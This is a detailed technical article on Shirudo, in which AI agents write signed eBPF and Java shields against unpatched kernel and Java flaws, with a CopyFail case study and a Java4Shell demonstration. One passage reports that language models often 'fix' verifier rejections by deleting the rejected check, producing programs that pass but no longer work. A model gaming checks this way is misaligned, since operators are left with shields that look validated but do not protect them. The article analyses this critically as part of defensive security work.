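This trade-off predates eBPF. In *Talos*, Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2016) studied configuration workarounds, in which an administrator switches off a feature so that its vulnerable code never runs. They found such settings for only 25.2% of vulnerabilities, because developers don't design settings with future flaws in mind. The kernel's hooks have a similar weakness.

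Huang and Dokic (2024) describe a more systematic way to find places to intervene. Their method traces every path from the start of a program to the vulnerable statement. The code immediately after each condition tested along a path is a candidate, because blocking it cuts off the rest of that path. Blocking a candidate near the start tends to affect more legitimate work than blocking one near the end. The author of an eBPF shield has a similar list of candidates but can use only those with a usable hook, and the nearest of these may be far from the fault.

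In Shirudo's own tests, turning a detector into a mitigation often meant widening its scope, with increasingly aggressive side effects. For example, Fastabend and his co-authors write that eBPF can observe CopyFail "much deeper in the stack" than socket creation, where it can block the attack. They conclude that a human has to decide whether the resulting mitigation is worth having. Zorz explains that an attack and a normal request may use the same operation, so blocking it outright can take the service offline. The operator may have put off rebooting to avoid that same outage.

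### Monitoring and enforcing

One way to discover a shield's side effects is to run it in monitoring mode, where it records the requests it would have refused but still allows them. In enforcing mode, it makes the same checks and refuses those requests. In the pseudocode above, only the last decision differs between the two modes.

Cloudflare did this in two stages, with a separate eBPF program for each. It attached the first to the system call that creates sockets, and counted each application's requests for AF_ALG sockets. Within hours it had data from hundreds of thousands of servers. The data confirmed that the only legitimate user was an internal service the engineers already knew about. Cloudflare switched on the second program, which refuses such requests, only after this check.

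Shirudo can collect similar information. In an example from the developers' slides, a shield for network connections counts how many it has allowed and denied, and sends the totals to an outside monitoring system. These counts remain useful after the operator starts enforcing, because a sudden rise in denied connections may mean that someone is attacking the machine or that the shield has broken an application.

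Monitoring shows only what happens while it is running, so a backup program that needs the blocked operation once a month will probably not appear in a few hours of data. Cloudflare had so many servers that even rare uses had a good chance of appearing. A company with three servers would learn much less in the same time, and might do better to search its software for uses of the operation.

The machine also remains vulnerable throughout. Cloudflare had some protection in the meantime because its security software watches for unusual behaviour. In an internal test, the software recognised the exploit within minutes without a rule for CopyFail. But detecting an exploit doesn't stop it, and an attacker who gains full control can do a lot in a few minutes. When an exploit is already public, an operator may reasonably skip most of the monitoring and accept the risk of breaking something.

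### Damage that a shield leaves behind

A shield affects only what happens after it is loaded. CopyFail changed the kernel's in-memory copy of a file, which could be a program that runs with full privileges. If an attacker had already done this, blocking new AF_ALG sockets would not restore the original contents, and everyone on the machine would keep using the altered program until the kernel discarded the copy. An attacker with full control could also have created a new account or installed other software, which would keep working without the original flaw.

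The shield may also fail to stop an attacker who prepared before it was loaded. A check that runs when a program binds a socket does not affect sockets that are already bound, so an attacker who had one open could still use it. To be sure that no such sockets remain, the operator would have to restart or kill the programs that hold them.

Cloudflare therefore investigated its servers separately, on the principle "assume compromise until you can prove otherwise". The exploit leaves a distinctive trace in the kernel's logs, so the security team searched for it in logs going back to 48 hours before the disclosure. They also reconstructed who had logged in to the affected systems and what commands they had run, compared system files with known good versions, and looked for hidden software and unusual network connections. They found no sign of an attack.

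The log search covered 48 hours, which was rather short because the fix had been public in mainline for about a month and anyone could have worked out the flaw from it. The checks for changed files and hidden software would have caught many earlier intrusions, but not necessarily one in which the attacker copied some data and left. An operator who loads a shield several weeks after a fix is published has at least that many weeks of logs to search.

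## How do AI agents write shields, and how often do the shields work?

Shirudo's developers want AI agents to do most of the work that Cloudflare's engineers did by hand for CopyFail. In their one large published test of this idea, a language model wrote working detectors for 317 of 489 serious kernel flaws. They had only 30 verified mitigations at the time, so they could detect far more attacks than they could stop.

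### From a disclosure to an approved shield

An agent can either search an application for new flaws or work from flaws that others have disclosed, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). For kernel flaws, Fastabend and his co-authors also have the agent read the public archive of the kernel mailing lists, where developers often discuss a fix before the flaw has a CVE. Anyone can post to these lists, so the agent may read mistaken or deliberately misleading posts.

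The fix, if one exists, is the most useful thing for the agent to find. Suppose a kernel function copies a message into a 64-byte space without checking its length, and the fix adds a line that rejects longer messages. The fix shows the agent that it should watch that function for messages longer than 64 bytes. The agent also has to find out which of the operator's machines run the affected code.

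Next, the agent builds a reproducer, which in this example could be a short program that sends a 200-byte message to a test machine running the vulnerable kernel. If the kernel crashes or reports a memory error in that function, the agent has probably understood the flaw.

This step is close to writing an exploit, and attackers can use agents for it too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so keeping the details secret until a fix is ready protects people less than it used to. Shirudo's developers often put the reproducer in the same package as the shield, for testing and debugging. An operator who shared such a package widely would also share a way to trigger the flaw.

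The agent then chooses a hook. A detector can attach to the start of the copying function, where the length is available. A mitigation has to attach where eBPF can block an operation, which may be much earlier. If eBPF can only block the creation of the socket that carries the messages, the shield has to block the short messages along with the long ones.

After writing the program, the agent compiles it and tries to load it. If the verifier rejects the program, the agent reads the error, changes the code and tries again. Shirudo's tools use structured input and output, so the agent doesn't have to interpret screens designed for people.

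Once the program loads, the agent runs the reproducer with and without the shield. The attack has to succeed without the shield, because otherwise its failure with the shield wouldn't show that the shield works. The agent also has to test legitimate requests. In the example, messages become dangerous at 65 bytes. A shield that refused messages of 64 bytes or more would stop the 200-byte reproducer but also break an application that sends 64-byte messages.

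An agent can test only the legitimate uses it thinks of, so the shield should next run in monitoring mode on real machines. In a passage quoted by The Hacker News, Cisco promises that a shield "only graduates to active blocking when the evidence says it's safe" and is retired when the real patch arrives. The passage doesn't define how much evidence is enough, so the operator has to make that difficult decision.

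The operator then approves and signs the shield. In the developers' workflow, tagging a new version in the code repository builds and publishes the package, which the target machines can then fetch automatically. Careful review therefore has to happen before the tag, because the shield may reach the machines without anyone looking at it again.

People can write shields too. Bisi, who tried Isovalent's training lab, describes a lifecycle in which an engineer or a security team writes the upatch. The main argument for using agents is that there are too many flaws for people to handle quickly enough.

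### The test on 489 kernel flaws

For their experiment, Fastabend and his co-authors selected 489 kernel CVEs from June to September 2026 that were both high in severity and reproducible. A language model then tried to write a detector for each one. They presented the results in October:

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detector loaded and passed a health check and its reproducer test | 317 | 65% |
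| Failed to load: kernel module missing | 89 | 18% |
| Failed to load: verifier rejected the program and nobody resolved the problem | 34 | 7% |
| Failed to load: hook function inlined or otherwise missing | 22 | 4% |
| No program generated: source reference unknown | 20 | 4% |
| Failed to load: kernel refused to attach the program | 7 | 1% |

The largest group of failures probably had more to do with the test machines than with the model. Many drivers and other kernel features are modules, and an eBPF program cannot attach to a function in a module that the running kernel doesn't have. Without these 89 cases, the success rate is 317 out of 400, or 79%.

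Linux loads some modules automatically when a program first asks for the feature they provide, so an attacker might be able to load the vulnerable module on a machine where the detector had failed to attach because the module wasn't loaded. If nobody needs the module, an operator could block it from loading, which is simpler than using a shield.

The 22 missing hooks result from a limit of the kernel build, though a model might have avoided some of these failures by choosing a different function. The slides include no explanation for the 20 unknown source references, but the most likely reason is that the system could not match the flaw's description to the right place in the code.

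A success rate of 65% is impressive for code that has to run inside the kernel, but it applies to a favourable selection of flaws. At the recent rate Beale counted, about 3,000 kernel CVEs per quarter, four months would produce about 4,000, so the experiment covered roughly one in eight. The flaws were selected for high severity, which makes sense because harmless bugs don't need shields, but also for reproducibility, which makes the task easier.

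For example, it leaves out almost half of the concurrency bugs that Bai and colleagues studied. These bugs are probably among the hardest to detect with eBPF, because there may be no single bad value to look for. The success rate for all serious kernel flaws is therefore probably below 65%.

The developers also tested their own system, and a test with a reproducer is fairly easy to pass. It checks whether the detector notices one version of the attack, so a detector could pass even if it missed other versions or raised an alarm every time anyone used the function. The health check presumably confirms that the machine still works with the detector loaded, but the slides don't define it or give a false-alarm rate.

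In the developers' design, the agent also generates test cases. If the same model writes both the reproducer and the detector, it may make the same mistake in each. For example, both might cover only one type of network connection when an attacker could also reach the flaw through another. The detector would then pass the test but miss that attack. Testing with a reproducer from the person who found the flaw, or from an automatic tester such as syzbot, would provide better evidence that the detector works.

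The published results omit the model's name and the number of attempts it had for each flaw, so it is hard to judge how much a newer model would improve them. These appear to be the latest figures. The November announcements focused on a single demonstration, in which OpenAI's Codex wrote a shield for Java.

### From detectors to mitigations

The 30 mitigations verified so far cover 6% of the 489 flaws, or 9% of the 317 for which the model wrote a working detector. The model's success rate at writing mitigations is unknown, because Fastabend and his co-authors don't report how many detectors they tried to convert. They call it "an open question" how many of the detectors can become mitigations, so the final share could be considerably higher.

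It is unlikely to reach 65% soon, though, because the kernel has so few places where eBPF can block an attack. A better model may find one that a weaker model misses, but it is limited to the hooks the kernel has. Since mitigations often have to be broader than the detectors they came from, some of the 30 may block so much legitimate work that an operator would rather leave the flaw open.

For an operator who wants to postpone a reboot, the number of mitigations matters much more than the number of detectors. A detector's alarm is still useful, because the operator can then isolate the affected machine, search others for the same attacker and reboot the most exposed servers first. But having no alarm doesn't prove that nobody has attacked, since the attacker may have used a version of the attack that the detector misses.

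### Getting past the verifier

The 34 unresolved rejections in the experiment reflect a familiar problem for eBPF developers. The verifier's error messages often give little indication of why it could not prove a program safe.

For *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), Zheng, Ji and colleagues collected 936 reports of possible rejections from programmers' forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests. They rebuilt the programs and reproduced 235 rejections on a recent kernel. In 47% of these, the kernel returned only EINVAL, a general code for "invalid argument". The verifier also keeps a detailed log, but the log's final message can be almost as vague. One common message appeared in 28 rejections with nine different causes.

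The difficulty is that the verifier reports the instruction where it stopped, which may come well after the mistake. In one case, a program looked for part of a network packet in one of two places, depending on the type of packet. It correctly checked that the address it found was inside the packet before reading from it. But the compiler had combined the two possibilities in a way that meant the verifier could no longer determine where the address came from. The verifier therefore treated the address as an ordinary number and rejected the read, even though the source code was correct.

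Programmers had made a mistake in 191 of the 235 rejections, typically by using a number as a length without limiting it first or failing to check whether a lookup had found anything. In the other 44, or 19%, the source was correct and the problem was in the compiler, the environment or the verifier. An agent that assumes its own code is wrong could waste many attempts rewriting a correct program that only needs a different compiler setting.

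Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool, bpfix, that searches the verifier's log for the point where the proof broke down and explains what the program has to establish. They then gave three language models 75 faulty programs to repair, with either the raw log or the explanation from bpfix. A repair counted only if it passed the verifier, worked correctly and still did what the original program was meant to do. The table gives the number of successful repairs out of 75:

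| Model | Raw log, one attempt | bpfix, one attempt | Raw log, with a retry | bpfix, with a retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 | 38 | 30 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 | 38 | 47 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Better explanations helped every model, but a second attempt helped GLM 5.2 even more. Coding agents normally get many attempts, and the study didn't include the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it probably underestimates what an agent working on shields can do today. That would fit the Shirudo experiment, where unresolved rejections affected only 7% of the flaws.

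The failed repairs are more worrying, because many of them passed the verifier. Given the raw log and one attempt, GLM 5.2 produced 64 programs that passed, but 36 of them were wrong. Eleven didn't work properly, and 25 no longer did what the original was meant to do. Even with bpfix, 31 of the 69 programs that passed were wrong.

A model can often satisfy the verifier by deleting the code that the verifier rejects. If that code is the line that reads a message's length, deleting it removes the error but leaves a shield that no longer checks the length. An agent should therefore repeat the tests with the exploit and with legitimate traffic after every repair, however small.

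### Bugs that the verifier accepts

People make similar mistakes. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes nine kinds of bug that the verifier accepts, and reports nine bugs found in published eBPF programs, some of which are widely used. Developers have since fixed eight of those bugs. The verifier was mostly working as intended when it accepted them, because it doesn't check whether a program does what its author meant.

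Some of the bugs would be serious in a shield. Meta's load balancer Katran, which distributes network traffic among servers, had a line meant to compare two values, but the programmer typed one equals sign where C requires two. The line therefore copied the second value over the first, and the condition was true whenever that value wasn't zero. This affected only some statistics in Katran, but the same mistake in a shield could make a narrow rule apply to almost every request.

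Another bug involved the codes that a program returns to accept or reject a network packet. At one of the kernel's network hooks, 2 means "let the packet through", while at another it means "drop it". A caching program called BMC returned 2 at the second hook to let packets through, so it dropped them instead. The verifier accepts the wrong code as well as the right one. A shield with this bug would still stop the attack, so a test with only the reproducer would not reveal the problem.

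Detectors can have dangerous bugs too, even though they block nothing. The monitoring program bashreadline, which records the commands people type, prepared an 84-byte record for each command without clearing the memory first. When a command was short, the rest of the record contained leftover kernel data, including kernel addresses. Linux loads the kernel at a random address at each boot because many exploits depend on that address, and Dasu and colleagues could work it out from the leaked data. Another program, filetop, copied up to 4,096 bytes for each file name, however short the name was, and leaked addresses in the same way.

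In Shirudo, a detector with one of these bugs could send kernel addresses to the outside monitoring system along with its normal data. Those addresses might help an attacker who gained access to the monitoring data. An operator could easily miss the leak because the detector would appear to work normally.

Heimdall translates eBPF programs from C into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. A language model writes the translation, and a separate program tries to prove that it behaves like the original. If the two behave differently, the system looks for a mistake in the translation or a bug in the original. This process revealed the nine bugs. The system proved that 109 of 115 translations were equivalent to the originals.

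Part of the benefit comes from Aya, a Rust library for writing eBPF programs. For example, two of the C programs gave the wrong length when they asked the kernel for a running program's name, so they cut the name short. The corresponding Aya function doesn't take a length, which makes this mistake impossible. Aya also makes it harder to ignore errors. Across the 115 programs, Dasu and colleagues found 137 places where the C code didn't check whether a call to the kernel had succeeded.

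These methods are a useful addition to the verifier, but they cannot show whether a shield blocks the right thing. Heimdall has no description of what a program is meant to do, so it can prove only that two versions of it do the same thing, and both may fail to stop the attack. The best evidence that a shield works still comes from testing it against several versions of the exploit and with a realistic range of legitimate work.

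### Code or a policy language

These bugs are relevant to the decision to let Shirudo's agents write programs instead of rules in a policy language. Graf and Rice explain that in early attempts to use agents for security, the agents worked with the same tools as people, such as consoles, configuration files and policy languages. People need such tools to hide most of the machine's details. An agent can absorb far more detail and, Graf and Rice write, "doesn't mind reverse engineering several million lines of assembly code".

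Graf and Rice are right that a policy language can limit which detectors an agent can write. A detector may have to store a value from one request and compare it with a value from the next, or follow a chain of references through the kernel's memory. If the policy language doesn't support these operations, an agent can't write the detector, however well it understands the flaw.

But a restricted language also limits the harm that a mistake can do. In plain words, a rule against CopyFail might look like this:

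```
when:    a program creates a socket
if:      the socket type is AF_ALG
unless:  the program is /usr/bin/backup
then:    refuse
```

A reviewer can see in a minute what these four lines will block. The rule can still be wrong, for example if the operator forgot another program that needs these sockets. But it can't leak kernel memory or return a code that means the opposite of what its author intended, because the author doesn't write the code that handles memory and return codes. Engineers write that code once, in the software that enforces the rules, and everyone who uses the software helps test it. A program that an agent has just written has had no such testing, though wide use doesn't catch every bug, as Katran shows.

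Policies have also been useful in Cisco's Live Protect, the feature built on Tetragon. Operators load them onto Nexus network switches to block the conditions that a known exploit needs. Isovalent gives the example of an unauthorised process starting.

Mitigations need more careful review than detectors because they can refuse a request by mistake, but they are probably also easier to express as rules. A mitigation usually has to act where the kernel is about to allow or refuse a request, and the decision may depend on a few facts, such as the type of socket and the program that asked for it. Detectors more often need complicated code. An operator could therefore let agents write detectors as programs and require a simple rule for most mitigations. This would rule out some precise mitigations, and the developers haven't reported how many of their 30 would fit into a policy language.

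Speed is the other argument for code. According to Wheatley, Graf considers consoles and policy languages too slow for agents, which can deploy signed shields in milliseconds. Cisco similarly contrasts Shirudo with "human-paced policy updates". But as long as a person has to approve each shield, the process can't be faster than that person's review. If writing code instead of a rule saves the agent ten minutes but adds an hour to the review, the shield reaches the machines 50 minutes later than a rule would.

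The agent could explain its program to the reviewer, but the reviewer would then be relying on the same model that may have made the mistake. A different model could review the code and would probably catch some of the errors. Using Rust and Aya instead of C would also prevent several of the bugs that Dasu and colleagues found, without limiting agents to a fixed set of rules. The person who approves the shield would still have to understand a whole program, possibly while an exploit is already public.

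## What did the Java4Shell demonstration show?

For the launch demonstration, Codex wrote a shield that blocked an attack through the Java4Shell flaw. The shield was an extra check inside Java and did not use eBPF. OpenAI calls the demonstration a "controlled test". It suggests that an AI agent can write a working shield for a Java application, but the flaw was unusually convenient, and nobody has said how long the shield took to make.

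### The flaw in Java's Base64 decoder

Base64 is a way of writing binary data, such as an image or an encryption key, as ordinary text. Web applications decode it frequently, because login tokens, cookies and uploaded files often arrive in this form. Most Java applications use a decoder that comes with Java.

A Java application runs inside a Java virtual machine (JVM), a program that checks the application's memory use and normally stops it from writing past the end of an array, a fixed-size block of memory. But some of the JVM's own code runs without these checks. Foojay's *Java4Shell From the JVM Side* (2026) explains that OpenJDK includes a hand-written machine-code version of the Base64 decoder, called an intrinsic, that handles 64 characters at a time. On processors with the right instructions, the JVM switches to the intrinsic once an application has used the decoder often enough, which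 takes only moments on a busy server.

*Java4Shell* (2026), which the security firm Calif published on 17 November, traces the flaw to the part of the intrinsic that handles the last few characters. Certain malformed inputs make it calculate a negative length, and it then overruns the array by about 62 bytes. Java does refuse the input in the end, but the overrun may already have damaged neighbouring data. Lemire (2026), in *Java4Shell*, confirms that such an input is not valid Base64 and that a correct decoder would refuse it.

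The flaw affects unpatched copies of OpenJDK 17.0.6 and later, including versions 21, 25 and 27, and the many Java distributions built from OpenJDK, such as those from Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat. The intrinsic runs only on fairly recent Intel and AMD processors, mostly in servers, and ARM processors use different code, so the same application can be vulnerable on one machine and safe on another. *Java4Shell Remote Code Execution (RCE) Vulnerability* (2026), from Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, estimates that less than 5% of the deployments on the company's main hosted service use a vulnerable processor.

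### Severity and the official fix

Calif gives the flaw a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. Its researchers ran their own code in eleven widely used products with default settings. The attack required no login on six of them: Keycloak, Jira, Confluence, Artifactory, Jenkins and PingFederate. On Elasticsearch, Kafka, Solr, Gerrit and Spinnaker, the attacker had to log in first. According to Elastic, an attacker without a login can crash an Elasticsearch server but needs an account with at least read access to take control of it.

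Condon (2026), in *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938*, is less alarmed. Condon's colleagues at the security company VulnCheck reproduced the flaw and could easily crash a server if they could reach the decoder. Taking control of a server was much harder and required separate work for each application. On the day of disclosure, Condon knew of no real attacks and did not expect widespread ones. That could change quickly, because a Calif researcher using AI found the flaw in an hour and had a working exploit two hours later, for less than $200 in model costs.

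*Java4Shell* (Delgado, 2026) reports that Oracle released fixes on the same day as Calif's disclosure. But Elasticsearch comes with its own copy of Java, so its users generally had to wait for Elastic to release a version with the fixed copy. On 18 November Elastic was still preparing that update, which it expected to include in Elasticsearch 9.5.7 and several other releases. The demonstration was a realistic example of the patch gap because it used Elasticsearch 9.5.5, which lacked the Java fixes Oracle had already released.

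Other companies were also partway through patching. Upsun's *Java security patches* reports that by 19 November the hosting provider had patched its standard Java 21 image but only mitigated the flaw in its Java 25 image.

In the meantime, Elastic recommended switching off the intrinsic. This takes one line in a configuration file, but each server has to restart for it to take effect. Condon's colleagues tested this on OpenJDK 17, 21 and 25, and it stopped the faulty write each time. Operators with several Elasticsearch servers can restart them one at a time without interrupting the service, so they would not need a shield to avoid an outage, though it would save them some work and keep the faster decoder. A shield would be more valuable to someone with a single server, or to an operator who wants fewer restarts. Foojay's *What Java4Shell Teaches About Patching Java at AI Speed* (2026), an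 article from the Java vendor Azul, counts four Java runtime updates in 29 days.

### A shield made of Java bytecode

According to Zorz, Codex wrote an input check for the Base64 decoder, and the developers attached it to the running Elasticsearch process. When they sent the malicious input, the shield rejected it and Elasticsearch kept running.

The check was Java bytecode, which runs in a JVM and is unrelated to the eBPF bytecode that the kernel executes. Isovalent says Shirudo delivers mitigations to the "running kernel or workload", and this one went to the workload. Linuxiac confirms that the mitigation modified the decoder inside Elasticsearch.

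eBPF would have been a poor choice for this flaw because the decoding takes place entirely within the JVM. The application does not have to ask the kernel for anything between receiving the malformed text and making the faulty write, so there is no security checkpoint at which to stop it. The kernel does handle the incoming network data, but encryption usually hides the contents, and the kernel doesn't know which parts the application will decode. An eBPF program could still limit what attackers do after they take control, for example by preventing Elasticsearch from starting other programs. It could not prevent the crash.

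A shield inside the JVM can examine the text just before the decoder processes it. Once the JVM switches to the intrinsic, it stops running the Java code that the intrinsic replaces, so a check placed there would stop working on the busy servers that need it. Codex's check is presumably in the code that calls the intrinsic. The faulty machine code then remains in memory, but the dangerous input should never reach it.

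Java4Shell suits this approach well because the input that triggers it is never valid Base64, so the shield can reject it without refusing anything a correct decoder would accept. Cloudflare's shield for CopyFail, by contrast, had to distinguish an attacker from a legitimate program making the same request. The same Base64 check could probably protect Jenkins or Keycloak, since attacks on those products go through the same decoder.

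Even so, the check takes some care to write. Java's decoder has a variant for email that deliberately skips characters outside the Base64 alphabet, so a check that rejected every irregular input could break an application that relies on this.

### Attaching to a running process

Accounts of Shirudo differ on when a JVM can load a shield. According to Linuxiac, the developers modified Elasticsearch without restarting it. But Bisi, drawing on Shirudo's documentation, reports that JVMs load Java upatches at startup, and only if an operator has configured them to.

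Both statements could be true. These upatches are Java agents, which are add-ons that can change an application's bytecode and are unrelated to AI agents. A JVM can load a Java agent at startup, or later when another program requests it. Either way, the Java agent can change code that the application is already using.

The developers may have used the later method for the demonstration, while Shirudo's normal packages use the startup method. Or the JVM may load a small Shirudo component at startup, which then accepts new shields as they arrive. It's unclear from the published descriptions which is correct.

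If every new shield requires a JVM restart, the operator has to restart Elasticsearch anyway and could apply Elastic's workaround instead. If a component loaded in advance can accept new shields, one planned restart is enough, but only for operators who prepared before the flaw became public. Loading a Java agent into an unprepared JVM would be the most convenient option, but Java has displayed a warning when this happens since version 21 because its developers plan to block it by default in a later version. Operators who plan to rely on Java shields would benefit from trying to attach a harmless one to their own services before an emergency.

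The eBPF verifier does not examine Java upatches. Bisi reports that ordinary software outside the kernel verifies them instead. The JVM's bytecode rules prevent many memory errors, but upatches that reject the wrong inputs can still satisfy those rules.

### The 22 milliseconds in the log

The log of the demonstration records the rejection 22 milliseconds after the shield was in place. This shows only that the shield was working within 22 milliseconds of being attached. It doesn't measure how long Shirudo needs to respond to a vulnerability, because the interval includes however long the developers waited before sending the malicious input.

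That is useful to know, since a slow start would leave the application exposed for longer. But attaching the shield is the last step and was unlikely to take long. An operator would also want to know how long Codex took to understand the flaw, how many attempts it made, how much help it had, and how long a person spent reviewing the result. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026) notes that the published account does not include the total time from the vulnerability data to a shield ready for review.

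The dates only loosely limit how long the work took. Cisco and OpenAI announced the result six days after Calif's disclosure, so if Codex started from the public information, it took less than six days, and perhaps only an hour. Codex may also have started earlier, because Condon writes that some organisations knew about the flaw under an embargo and that word of it leaked.

This makes it impossible to compare Codex with Cloudflare's response to CopyFail, or with the target of well under 24 hours that Fastabend and his co-authors set. Elastic is a tougher comparison for this flaw, since it published its one-line workaround the day after the disclosure. A shield that arrived later would mainly have helped operators who could not restart.

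### A more demanding test

Zorz notes that the people who built Shirudo also ran the test and set its conditions. That is normal for a launch demonstration, and nothing suggests they misreported the result. The larger problem is that the attack on Elasticsearch might have failed even without the shield.

Condon's colleagues found that a single malicious request usually doesn't crash a server with default settings, because the misplaced data mostly lands in memory where it does no harm. The faulty decoder also eventually rejects the input, so an unprotected server could have returned an error and kept running, just as the protected one did. The rejection in the log is better evidence that the shield worked than the server's continued operation, if the message came from the shield and not from Java's usual error handling.

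The developers could remove this doubt by attacking two identical servers, one with the shield and one without. Both would need a vulnerable processor and enough previous traffic for the JVM to have switched to the intrinsic. If the same series of attacks crashed only the unprotected server, that would show that the shield had prevented the other from crashing. Zorz, Linuxiac and MoveTheNeedle.news do not mention such a comparison.

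The attacks should also vary. Calif notes that older builds of OpenJDK 17 require a different input from newer ones, so a shield that recognised only one input could pass a test on one build and fail on another. Attackers may also reach the decoder through its other variants, or through parts of Elasticsearch that the original exploit did not use. Ideally, the exploits would come from people who had not seen the shield. VulnCheck is an obvious candidate because it had developed its own full exploit by the evening of 17 November.

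Legitimate traffic needs as much attention as attacks do. MoveTheNeedle.news notes that a public search service receives a much wider range of requests than an internal tool running the same software. The developers could replay a few days of recorded requests on both servers and compare the answers. This would show, for example, whether the shield rejected slightly irregular data that the original decoder accepted.

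They should also measure the slowdown. When a Java agent changes code that is in use, the JVM typically has to discard its optimised version and produce a new one, so the application may briefly run more slowly. After that, the check adds work each time the application decodes something. The added work should be negligible if the check looks only at the end of the text. If it reads every character, it could use up much of the time the intrinsic saves, and switching off the intrinsic might be just as good.

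The demonstration covered one flaw in one service, so even a perfect result would not give a success rate, as the experiment with 489 kernel flaws did for detectors. Java4Shell is also easier to shield than many application flaws because the dangerous input has no legitimate use. A harder test would be a flaw that lets an attacker make a valid request without having permission to make it. Codex would then have to work out who should have access, and the faulty code might not contain that information.

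## What prevents an attacker from forging or removing a shield?

On a machine running Shirudo, the kernel accepts an eBPF program only if the operator has signed it, even when the administrator tries to load it. Other rules stop the administrator from removing shields or changing their files, and a security chip records each change. The design aims to stop attackers from bypassing or disabling the protection even with administrator rights, and OpenNET's *Cisco и OpenAI развивают Shirudo, BPF-платформу для блокирования уязвимостей до их исправления* (2026) says they can't. This holds only while the kernel and the boot process are intact, and the signature doesn't yet cover every step of putting a shield in place.

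### Root and the kernel

Intruders usually try to gain the rights of root, the Linux administrator account, which can read every file, stop every program and change most settings. An intruder with root rights on a protected machine might remove a shield to reopen a way into the kernel, and might also load their own eBPF programs.

Linux does not normally prevent an attacker from forging or removing a shield. Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KrakenGuard* that CAP_BPF, the permission for using eBPF, is too broad. A process with this permission can load programs onto many different hooks, and a malicious process can use them to watch sensitive activity, read kernel memory or disrupt the system. Some attackers use eBPF programs to build rootkits, which are tools for hiding an intrusion. *Analyzing eBPF rootkits through the MITRE ATT&CK framework* (2026) found that these rootkits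 mostly serve to stay hidden and keep access. For example, a rootkit can remove its own files from the list that an administrator sees. The verifier doesn't prevent this, because such a program can be safe for the kernel to run.

Root access doesn't give an attacker direct control of the kernel. On Intel and AMD processors, the kernel runs at a privilege level called ring 0, while all other programs, including root's, run in ring 3. If a program in ring 3 tries to use memory reserved for ring 0, the processor blocks the attempt.

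Garrett's *Linux Lockdown and Hibernation (again)* (2026) explains that for a long time, little stopped root from changing the kernel. Root could load a kernel module that made any change it liked, or instruct a hardware device to write directly into the kernel's memory. Linux now has a lockdown mode that blocks many of these methods, but not every machine uses it. Shirudo's eBPF rules offer little protection on a machine where root can still load any module.

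### From the operator's build to the target

Suppose an operator has approved a shield for a flaw in the kernel's network code. The operator first describes the package in a file called a Beefile, which lists the upatch, a manifest that explains what the upatch is, and any other files that belong with it.

The operator then has to sign the upatch, which is harder for eBPF than for an ordinary file. The software that loads an eBPF program usually has to adjust it first, for example to match how a particular kernel arranges its data, and any adjustment would invalidate a signature on the program. Shirudo avoids this with a small loader that is itself an eBPF program. It runs inside the kernel, takes the shield from an accompanying block of data, adjusts it and loads it. The loader and the data remain exactly as the operator signed them.

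The signature depends on a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The operator signs the hash with a private key, and the target checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures. The signature may cover both the loader and the data, or only the loader, which must then check the data. The kernel also supports ML-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

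Next, the operator publishes the package in a registry, usually the kind companies use to store containers. The target fetches the package and compares its hash with the expected one. The kernel then checks the loader's signature and runs the loader, and the verifier examines the shield as it would any other eBPF program. Finally, Shirudo records the event in the TPM, the machine's security chip. Bisi notes that the operator can later compare this record with the packages they shipped, without being connected to the machine.

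An intruder who takes over only the registry can delete or withhold packages, but can't change a shield without invalidating its signature. The registry is therefore much less sensitive than the signing key, though it should stay private if any packages contain reproducers.

### The update list

Each target uses an append-only list, called the tree manifest, that specifies which upatches to load, in what order, and which to remove. The operator makes changes by adding entries with higher numbers, never by editing old ones. Each entry adds or deletes an upatch and has a selector that determines which machines it applies to. Entries that add an upatch also include the package's location and hash.

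For example, an operator with two kernel builds might publish this list, in which the names and build IDs are invented:

| Number | Operation | Upatch | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | net-shield-1 | Kernel build 7f3a |
| 2 | Add | net-shield-2 | Kernel build 9c21 |
| 3 | Delete | net-shield-1 | Kernel build 7f3a |
| 4 | Add | net-shield-3 | Kernel build 7f3a |

The operator has found that net-shield-1 blocks legitimate traffic and replaced it. A target with build 7f3a that last processed entry 2 detects that the list now goes up to 4, so it removes the faulty shield and loads the new one. A target with build 9c21 keeps net-shield-2 because entries 3 and 4 don't apply to it, but it still records that it has reached entry 4.

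The numbers help protect against an attacker who replays an old version of the list. A target that has already reached 4 can detect a problem if the registry offers it a list that ends at 2. Signatures alone would not reveal the replay, because the operator did sign net-shield-1.

In this example, the operator removes the faulty shield before loading its replacement, so the target has no shield between entries 3 and 4. If the new package fails to load, the target stays exposed. The operator could load the replacement first, provided that the two shields can run side by side and the faulty one can stay in place a little longer.

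### Protection from the start of the boot

Shirudo starts from the initrd, a small temporary file system that Linux uses during boot before it switches to the main disk. At that point the machine normally has no logged-in users and no web server that an attacker could take over, so Shirudo can put its rules in place before an intruder can interfere.

An early step is to give the kernel the operator's public key. The kernel stores keys in keyrings, and the developers have added one solely for signed eBPF loaders. By default, this keyring is empty and sealed, so nobody can add a key. To use it, an operator starts the kernel with a special option that leaves it open. The system's startup software then adds the key and seals the keyring, after which even root can't add another. A staging mode for tests also accepts keys supplied by a user, so an operator would have to make sure that no production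 machine remained in this mode.

Kernel Dispatch's *SELinux and keyring races fixed, Braille serial support added* (2026) describes a flaw in the kernel's general code for adding keys that could let a key into a keyring as it was being sealed. The kernel looked up the keyring's restrictions before locking it, so it could miss a restriction that another process was imposing at the same moment. Developers fixed this in October. The flaw would probably have been hard to use against Shirudo, because an attacker would need a program running at just the right time during boot.

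Shirudo then loads a BPF LSM program that acts as a gate. Programs manage eBPF through a single system call, bpf, and the gate checks every use of it, even by root. When a program asks to load eBPF code, the gate can base its decision on whether the signature was valid, which keyring the key came from and which key it was.

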